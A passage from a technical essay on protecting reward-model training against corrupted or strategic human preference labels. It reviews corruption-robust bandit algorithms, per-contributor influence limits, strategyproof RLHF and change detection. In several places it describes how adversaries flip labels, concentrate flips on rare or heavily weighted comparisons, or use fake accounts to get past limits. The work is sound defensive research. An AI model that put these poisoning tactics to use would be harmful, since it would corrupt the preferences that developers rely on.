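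|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 3 | 2.97 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Clipping doesn't reduce the effect of a label on the unfamiliar tied pair in the third row, which is fifteen times that of a label on a familiar tie. The uncertainty weight reduces this effect to a sixth. It doesn't reduce the effect of the surprising label in the second row, but that effect is already small because the model has plenty of evidence about the comparison.

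The weight is also the same whichever label arrives, so it avoids the exaggerated preferences that clipping produces.

RCDB itself is not a one-pass method, because it refits the model to all stored labels in every round. But it fixes each weight when the comparison arrives, so a filter could use the same weight:

m_new = m + w Σg (y − p) / (1 + w p(1 − p) gᵀΣg).

This is WoLF's update for binary labels, with a weight that depends on the comparison instead of the innovation. In the earlier example of a confident prediction about an unfamiliar comparison, one label for B lowered the reward difference by 9.0. With this weight and χ = 0.5, the same label lowers it by 1.5. The guarantee of Di and colleagues covers the refitted estimate and does not automatically extend to this filter.

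The protection slows learning. The recommended threshold is χ = √d/(C√κ), where d is the number of features, C is the number of flipped labels to guard against, and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. If comparisons are spread evenly over d independent features, with differences of length 1, labels receive full weight only after roughly 2C² comparisons. That is about 20,000 comparisons for 100 flips and two million for 1,000.

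### What a corruption budget costs

Researchers in this field measure performance by regret. In each round, one takes the gap between the best available output's reward and the reward of each output the learner chose, and regret is the sum of these gaps. For RCDB it is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. It grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The second term is the cost of the attack, and each flip adds at most an amount of order d/κ. After a million comparisons the two terms are equal at C = 1,000, or 0.1% of the labels. If the adversary can flip a fixed share of all labels, the second term grows as fast as T and the average loss need not vanish.

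Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better in general. For the part of the bound that concerns the attack, suppose one of d outputs is better than the rest. Whenever that output appears in a comparison, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss, and it stops after C such comparisons. Until then, the better output looks like all the others. The learner has to try many of the d outputs about C times each before it can find the better one, which takes on the order of dC comparisons. The proof assumes a linear link between rewards and probabilities, so it does not show that the bound is the best possible for the Bradley–Terry model.

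For the Bradley–Terry model, the factor 1/κ is about 400 if reward differences can reach 6 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. A second algorithm in the same paper removes this factor from the main √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because an adversary can choose to flip only the labels of comparisons with a nearly certain outcome.

The user also has to choose a budget for C, the number of flips, in advance. If the true number is below the budget, the bound holds with the budget in place of C, but if it is above, there is no useful guarantee. This is partly unavoidable, as Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can keep its average loss going to zero once the number of flips reaches the order of √T.

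The researchers tested RCDB in simulations with five features, 32 possible outputs and 2,000 rounds, and let the adversary flip 45 labels. One attack flipped the earliest labels, another flipped random labels, a third flipped only labels that agreed with the true preference, and the fourth flipped labels that went against one chosen inferior output. RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under every attack. One of the three, MaxPairUCB, selects comparisons by the same rule but has no uncertainty weights, so the weights probably account for the difference. The researchers tuned the other algorithms for each attack, while RCDB's threshold depended only on C. In a further test, regret grew linearly as the number of flips rose from 20 to 200.

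### What the adversary knows

These bounds assume a strong adversary, which acts after seeing the learner's choice. A weak adversary has to decide beforehand how it would corrupt each possible choice. The strong version is more realistic for human feedback because users see an answer before they vote on it.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why the difference between weak and strong adversaries matters when a learner estimates rewards by dividing each observation by the probability of making it. If the learner tries an action only 1% of the time, an error in its observed reward is multiplied by 100. A weak adversary can't exploit this, because the weight's rarity offsets its size on average. A strong adversary can wait and corrupt the reward only when the learner takes the rare action. This is another form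 of leverage, and Di and Gu's algorithm limits it directly.

Their regret bound is again of order d√T + dC for general sets of actions, even when the true rewards change from round to round. The best previous bound for this problem had a first term √d times as large. But the result applies to numerical rewards, not comparisons, and the general version is too slow to use in practice.

For stored datasets, theorists usually let the adversary corrupt a share ε of the data instead of a fixed number of labels. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, let the adversary alter the compared behaviour as well as the labels. The remaining error is nearly proportional to ε if the clean data cover every feature well, but of order √ε if they cover only the behaviour closest to the solution. With 1% of the data corrupted,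 these errors are 0.01 and 0.1, before constants. More data do not remove this part of the error in either case.

The method for well-covered data starts with a trimmed fit, a robust form of logistic regression. A one-pass filter cannot copy this step directly because the fit needs the stored dataset. Good coverage would still help a filter, because a comparison has less leverage when the model has already seen many like it.

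### Attacks on rare bad outcomes

An attack can do more harm when the learner cares mainly about its worst results. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth counts. In each of K episodes, the learner acts, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. The adversary may flip up to C of these labels. The algorithm uses the same uncertainty weights as RCDB, and its regret is at most of order

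(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

The number of features d and the slope κ play the same role as before, and α = 1 gives the same two terms as RCDB's bound. A smaller α raises both terms. With α = 0.2, the term for ordinary learning rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, while the amount each flip adds to the bound rises by a factor of 5.

CVaR can give a single bad outcome up to 1/α times its normal weight, although the weights still average 1. Ordinary estimation error is spread over many outcomes, so only part of it gets the extra weight. An adversary can concentrate its label flips on the outcomes that get the most weight.

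The experiments used a small simulated problem with two reward features, α = 0.2 and 6,000 episodes. With 20 flips, Ni and Lai obtained these average regrets over ten trials, where the ranges cover four attacks much like those used to test RCDB:

| | With uncertainty weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows how actions lead to outcomes | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Learner must estimate this too | 3,558–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

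The weights roughly halve the regret in the first case and reduce it by about 40% in the second. Both algorithms in the table allow for corruption, but the unweighted one needs a much larger margin of error to do so. A third algorithm, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either because its margin of error was smaller.

The third algorithm's apparent success hid an unreliable margin of error. In the simpler setting, the true reward stayed inside that margin throughout eight of ten trials with 60 flipped labels, but in none with 80, which is only 1.3% of the labels. Both algorithms that allowed for corruption kept the true reward inside their margins in every trial. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty weights reduce the performance lost in exchange for a guarantee, but not that having a guarantee always improves results.

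### Several biased sources

A count of flips does not describe raters who are slightly biased in every comparison. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources that each label the same comparison. For each source, they sum the gap between its probability of choosing A and the correct probability over K rounds, and cap the total at ω. A bias of half a percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds gives ω = 50.

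The analysis of this bias uses a special case in which the probability of choosing A is ½ plus the reward difference. A biased source adds an error to this probability, which is the mean of the 0-or-1 label, so the problem is equivalent to one with corrupted numerical rewards.

Ordinary learning can handle adversarial labels badly. Shi and colleagues describe an algorithm that pools all labels without weights, allows only for random noise, and then chooses whatever looks best within its margin of error. The wrong labels bias the fitted model, and the margin may exclude the true preferences. The algorithm can then keep making bad choices for a long time. Its worst-case regret is of order ω√K, capped at order K. For ω = 50 and K = 10,000, ω√K is 5,000.

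Their own algorithm, which gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, has a regret of order √(K/M) + ω when the learner knows how actions lead to outcomes. With four sources, each term is 50 in the example, for a total of 100, leaving out constants and the number of features. The gap between 5,000 and 100 comes from a worst case built for one type of learner, so standard reward-model training would not necessarily lose as much.

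Adding more sources reduces only the first term. If all the sources have the same bias, their average has it too. The theory also gives no useful protection against a constant bias. If every source favours long answers by five percentage points, ω is 0.05K, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The lower bound in the paper shows that no algorithm can then guarantee an average loss that goes to zero.

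### Limits per contributor

A limit per label lets people gain influence by submitting more labels. A filter could instead limit each person's total influence by keeping a running total of the pull of each contributor's labels and ignoring that person's further labels once the total reaches a limit A. Then n dishonest contributors can exert a total pull of at most nA, however many labels they submit.

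The limit also discards honest labels. Suppose ten people contribute 1,000 labels each and 990 people contribute ten each. A limit of ten labels per person keeps 10,000 of the 19,900 labels, which makes standard errors about 41% larger. In return, if an attacker submits 1,000 labels from one account, their share of the data falls from 4.8% to 0.1%.

Fake accounts can undo this. If the same attacker spreads the 1,000 labels over 100 accounts, every label gets through, and the attacker's share rises to 9.1%. This is nearly twice the share without any limit, because the limit removes half of the honest labels and none of the false ones.

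People may also distort their feedback without wanting to damage the model. An RLHF method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, and that even one strategic person can cause a substantially misaligned result.

Their method estimates each person's rewards separately and takes a cautious median of the estimates. For example, if five people value a quality at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.54 and the median is 0.5. If the last person claims a value of 3 instead, the average rises to 0.96 but the median stays at 0.5. The method is approximately strategyproof, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and labels grow, if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour. But they also prove that, in the worst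 case, any fully strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people.

Tournesol, a non-profit platform on which volunteers compare online videos, has a similar problem because anyone can join. Lê-Nguyên Hoang and colleagues developed robust voting methods in connection with it. One of them combines people's scores xᵢ for a video by finding the value z that minimises

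z²/(2L) + Σ wᵢ |z − xᵢ|,

where wᵢ is a person's voting right and L sets the strength of the limit. The second term alone would give a weighted median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and it ensures that a new participant can move z by at most L times their voting right.

The drawback is that small groups have little influence even when they agree. With L = 0.1 and voting rights of 1 each, five people who all give a score of 2 produce a result of only 0.5, and it takes twenty to reach 2.

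This guarantee also depends on who gets voting rights, since a hundred fake accounts with full rights could move the result a hundred times as far as one. Tournesol therefore gives more voting rights to accounts with an email address from a trusted domain and to people whom other trusted users vouch for, so an honest newcomer with neither has less influence.

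## How can the filter tell a bad label from a real change in preferences?

The filter can't tell from a single label, because a mistake and the first sign of a change look the same. Only later labels can separate them, since a change persists and a mistake usually doesn't. A filter that ignores surprising labels is therefore slow to follow real changes. Waiting for more labels doesn't always help, because a minority with its own tastes or a campaign of false labels is just as persistent as a real change.

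### How caution slows tracking

Suppose a filter with a constant gain of 0.2 has settled on the true value, which then jumps by 10. Without measurement noise, the plain filter removes a fifth of the remaining error at each step, so the error after n steps is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 1 at step 11. If the filter clips the innovation at 1, the estimate moves by 0.2 per step. A redescending rule that multiplies the innovation e by 1/(1 + e²) starts with a step of 0.02.

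| Rule | Shift caused by one false reading of 10 | Steps until the error after a jump of 10 is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | 2 | 11 |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.2 | about 45 |
| Redescending, fixed gain | 0.02 | about 260 |
| Redescending, variance can grow | 0.02 | 54 |

The gap between the methods grows with the size of the jump. If the true value jumps by 20 instead, the plain filter needs 3 more steps, clipping needs about 50 more, and the redescending rule with a fixed gain needs about 750 more.

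The last row uses the one-dimensional version of WoLF from Duran-Martin's thesis, with a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of 0.05, which give the plain filter a gain of 0.2. Because the discounted readings reduce WoLF's uncertainty by almost nothing, drift raises the variance of the prediction from 0.25 to about 1.4, and the gain rises with it. The error takes 40 steps to halve and then only 14 more to fall below 1. An rLS filter doesn't speed up in this way, because its variance doesn't depend on the size of the innovation.

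### A filter for jumps and a hybrid

Ruckdeschel also designed a filter for the opposite problem, in which the measurements are reliable but the state may jump. The Kalman filter divides each innovation e into a part K e, which it attributes to the state, and a part (1 − K)e, which it attributes to noise. The rLS filter clips the first part. The filter for innovation outliers clips the second at a height b and attributes everything else to the state:

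m = m⁻ + e − (1 − K)e × min(1, b/|(1 − K)e|).

With K = 0.2 and b = 1, a real jump of 10 moves the estimate by 9 in the first step, but so does a false reading of 10, which would move the plain filter's estimate by only 2. Ruckdeschel suggests the nickname "hysteric filter". The R package RobKF contains a version with a default threshold of 2, according to R Documentation's *A huberisation based innovative outlier robust Kalman filter*.

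His hybrid runs both filters side by side and normally reports the rLS estimate. If at least four of the rLS filter's last five innovations exceed the 99th percentile of their expected size, the hybrid treats this as a jump in the state, replaces the last five estimates with those of the jump filter, and continues from there. If 10% of readings are isolated gross errors, about one window of five in 2,200 will contain four or more of them, but an adversary can trigger the switch with four false readings in a row.

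Ruckdeschel tested the hybrid on the single simulated random walk described earlier, and added a run with both kinds of outlier. The mean squared errors were:

| | rLS | Jump filter | Hybrid | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Changes in the state | 6.54 | 0.83 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Additive outliers | 0.91 | 30.38 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| Both | 12.89 | 30.52 | 7.78 | 1.53 |
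| Both, leaving out observation 23 | 11.58 | 24.21 | 1.31 | 1.56 |

The hybrid is never the best of the four on a single kind of outlier, but it avoids the very large errors of the two filters it combines. Its weakness is a bad reading during a real change. Observation 23, for example, was an additive outlier during a trend. The hybrid had just switched to the jump filter, so it followed the outlier.

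The jump filter has no direct equivalent for preference labels. It needs a measurement that determines the state, but one comparison gives only one piece of information about thousands of parameters. Also, no finite reward difference can exactly match a label of 0 or 1.

### Keeping several explanations open

After a surprising reading, the probability distribution of the true value may have two peaks. Suppose a filter predicts 0 and receives 10, and a spike (a bad reading) and a jump (a real change) are equally likely explanations. The true value is then probably near 0 or near 10, but a filter that uses a single normal distribution may estimate 5, which neither explanation supports. *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* (Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2020) describes an algorithm that avoids this by running many Kalman filters in parallel.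 Each filter assumes a different history of spikes and jumps, and the algorithm keeps those that explain the data well. It can also add a jump at an earlier step, which helps when a change, such as a new trend, becomes visible only many readings later.

Duran-Martin combines WoLF with a related method that tracks the run length, the number of steps since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or, with a small probability κ, returns to zero. The method keeps a separate estimate for each possible run length and weights it by how well it predicts the data. In the regression test mentioned earlier, the coefficients had a 1% chance of changing at every step. Over 30 runs, the combination had a lower error than both the run-length method without WoLF and a model that assumed no changes.

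A change detector for preferences needs a realistic model of label errors. Suppose the reward model gives A a probability of 99.9%, a freshly reset model would predict a tie, and κ is 1%. One label for B then raises the probability of a change to 83%, so a detector that keeps only the most likely explanation would reset the model because of one wrong label. If we allow for 5% of labels being flipped, the probability of a change after that label is only 9%. A second label for B on a similar comparison raises it to about 50%, and a third to about 90%.

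Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If a preference falls from 90% to 50%, it takes about nine labels on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the change. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about a hundred. A reset is also a drastic response for a reward model, because it discards what the model has learned about every topic even if preferences have changed on only one. Some of the methods that Duran-Martin reviews increase the covariance instead, which keeps the current estimate but lets new labels move it further.

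### Changing tastes and new prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 book, says that people's preferences drift constantly as they gain experience. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) points out that this drift appears as label noise in methods that assume fixed preferences. Its method, NS-DPO, multiplies each label's loss by γ once for every time step since the label was given. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 of 100 time steps carry nearly two-thirds of the total weight instead of a fifth.

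The NS-DPO experiments simulated a sudden change in preferences by labelling the earlier comparisons in a dataset with one reward model and the later ones with another. When the switch came late and affected most of the labels, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than standard DPO. When the two reward models disagreed on no more than 70% of the comparisons, the methods did about equally well. NS-DPO also led by nearly 10% when opinions shifted gradually from one country's to another's. These changes were artificial and often extreme, so the tests don't show how quickly real preferences change or how much a live system would gain from NS-DPO.

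Discounting old labels has the same effect as the forgetting factor described earlier, which divides the filter's covariance by 1 − λ before each label. This can make the filter vulnerable to outliers in a new way. With λ = 0.01, the variance for a topic grows about 150-fold if the filter processes 500 labels on other topics in the meantime. The next label on that topic, right or wrong, may then have a very large effect. Adding a fixed drift matrix Q instead makes the variance grow by a constant amount per label, though it still needs an upper limit.

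The model is very uncertain about new kinds of prompt, so the weights designed to resist adversaries reduce the influence of labels on these prompts the most. This is reasonable if attackers can choose the prompts, but it delays learning about them. Raters may also disagree more on such prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, a 2026 paper, says that complex or ambiguous prompts typically draw more disagreement, which is a reason not to use one error rate for the whole stream.

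### When the language model changes

The best parameters for a reward model can change even if nobody's preferences do. As training alters the language model, its outputs move away from those that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the resulting errors to the reward model's being only an approximation of human preferences. The best approximation for the old outputs is generally not the best one for the new outputs, however many old labels there are, so the state that the filter estimates appears to move.

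Their remedy gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current outputs. The weight of a comparison is

w = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B).

The method needs no new labels, and it improved the final language model in experiments on summaries and chatbot answers. But if both answers in a comparison have become ten times as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 100, even if its label is wrong. The researchers' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. They describe a standard way to reduce large weights by raising all weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns 100 into 10, but it also corrects less of the shift.

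A live stream can supply labels on current outputs, provided the filter doesn't reject them as outliers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a model to score written critiques. At each iteration, it updates this model on human-labelled data to match the current critiques before using its scores for the remaining data.

### Minority preferences

A minority's labels conflict with the model's predictions for as long as the majority outnumbers it, so persistence alone doesn't protect them from the filter. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in image generation, using the term "minority samples" for both mistakes and valid but unusual tastes. In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred the image on the left and 7 preferred the one on the right, but the dataset's label favoured the right.

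Their method gives a label a higher score, and therefore less weight, if the model keeps predicting the opposite or if its predictions for that pair fluctuate during training. The researchers first tested the score by flipping 20% of the labels at random, and found that flipped labels had higher scores. This shows that the score can detect errors, but not that it can distinguish them from unusual tastes. The method isn't meant to distinguish them, because it gives less weight to both. For the pair with the 18 to 7 split, an accurate model would predict the left image with a probability of 72%. Clipping at 0.5 would raise this to 81%, and a symmetric loss would push it towards 100%.

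*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the same kind of disagreement in the opposite way. To train a reward model for a cultural minority, it keeps only the group's labels that disagree with the predictions of a general reward model, which make up between a third and a half of the data. The paper treats the discarded labels as generic preferences that the general model has already learned. It reports a data efficiency of 170–280%, where training on all the labels is 100%.

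This approach works because the researchers know which group the labels come from. A stream of anonymous labels lacks this information, and many datasets have removed it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each annotator's choices, and notes that HelpSteer2 originally contained only mean annotator scores. Some datasets also drop disputed comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree.

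If each label carried an identifier for the person who gave it, the filter could learn a small adjustment to the shared reward model for each person. For someone who consistently prefers short answers, the adjusted model would soon predict their labels, so those labels would stop being surprising. A careless rater's errors would follow no consistent pattern, so they would remain hard to predict. But an attacker who always favours the same product would look like a person with a strong taste. The labels alone can't show whether an adjustment is legitimate, so the developer has to decide whose preferences the shared model should follow.

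### Setting the threshold

For numerical measurements, Ruckdeschel sets the clipping height by the extra error a user will accept on clean data, called the insurance premium. This rule is harder to apply to preference labels because clipping them causes a bias that doesn't shrink as more labels arrive. If people prefer A 60% of the time, clipping at 0.5 overestimates the reward difference by 0.29, which exceeds the ordinary random error after about 50 labels on that pair. A threshold that adds little to the total error in a short stream can therefore account for most of it in a long one.

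The threshold can be set according to the filter's memory. If that memory covers about a hundred labels on a comparison with a 90% preference, a threshold of about 0.66 keeps the bias below the random error. Alternatively, the filter can use weights that depend only on the comparison, which cause no bias but increase the variance by a fixed proportion. If half the labels concern tied pairs and half concern 90% preferences, the weights p(1 − p) increase the variance by about 12% for a parameter that affects both equally.

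A trusted warm-up set helps a developer choose the remaining settings, including the starting estimate and the assumed flip rate. With 500 comparisons that have an obvious right answer, the developer can measure an error rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. This estimate is less informative about errors on close comparisons, and the trusted labels become outdated if preferences change.

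Refreshing the trusted set also tests whether preferences have really changed. They probably have if new labels from trusted raters move in the same direction as the public stream. If only the stream moves, the cause may be an attack or a different mix of users. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends similar monitoring of scores and disagreements, as well as independent tests of the language model trained on the rewards.

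### Reviewing suspicious labels

A filter can store suspicious labels until more comparisons of the same kind arrive. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses two thresholds to sort machine-generated labels for robot training. It trains on the labels that fit the reward model well, treats the most surprising ones as wrong, and saves human feedback for cases that the machine can't label reliably. The rule becomes stricter as training progresses, which suits a task with a fixed goal but would make later changes in preferences harder to follow on a live stream.

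Holding back only surprising labels has the same bias as clipping, because the labels that agree with the model take effect immediately. The filter should either eventually release all stored labels or choose which comparisons to delay without using their labels.

A second annotator can also introduce bias. Suppose people honestly prefer A 90% of the time, and the developer asks another person about every label for B. The outcome depends on what happens to the two answers:

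| Treatment of the second answer | Recorded preference for A |
|---|---|
| It replaces the first | 99% |
| A third person decides if the two disagree | 98% |
| The filter uses both | 90% |

The first two treatments remove honest minority choices even though nobody has made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that majority votes and tie-breaking annotators assume that disagreement has obscured a single correct label. Keeping both answers avoids this bias because it adds information without deleting any.

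Asking the same person again is a better way to detect a mistaken label. If the model predicts A with 90% probability and 5% of labels are flipped, a label for B reflects the person's actual preference about 68% of the time. A second B from the same person raises this to 98% if tastes are stable and errors are independent. The repeated comparisons above showed that real answers are less consistent, so the gain would be smaller.

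Asking raters the same question again takes time and money, and Zhang and colleagues consider relabelling almost impossible for large datasets. Recording response times takes less of both. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that response times can help a reward model infer previously unseen preferences. A quick answer may indicate a clear preference, but careless raters can also answer quickly.
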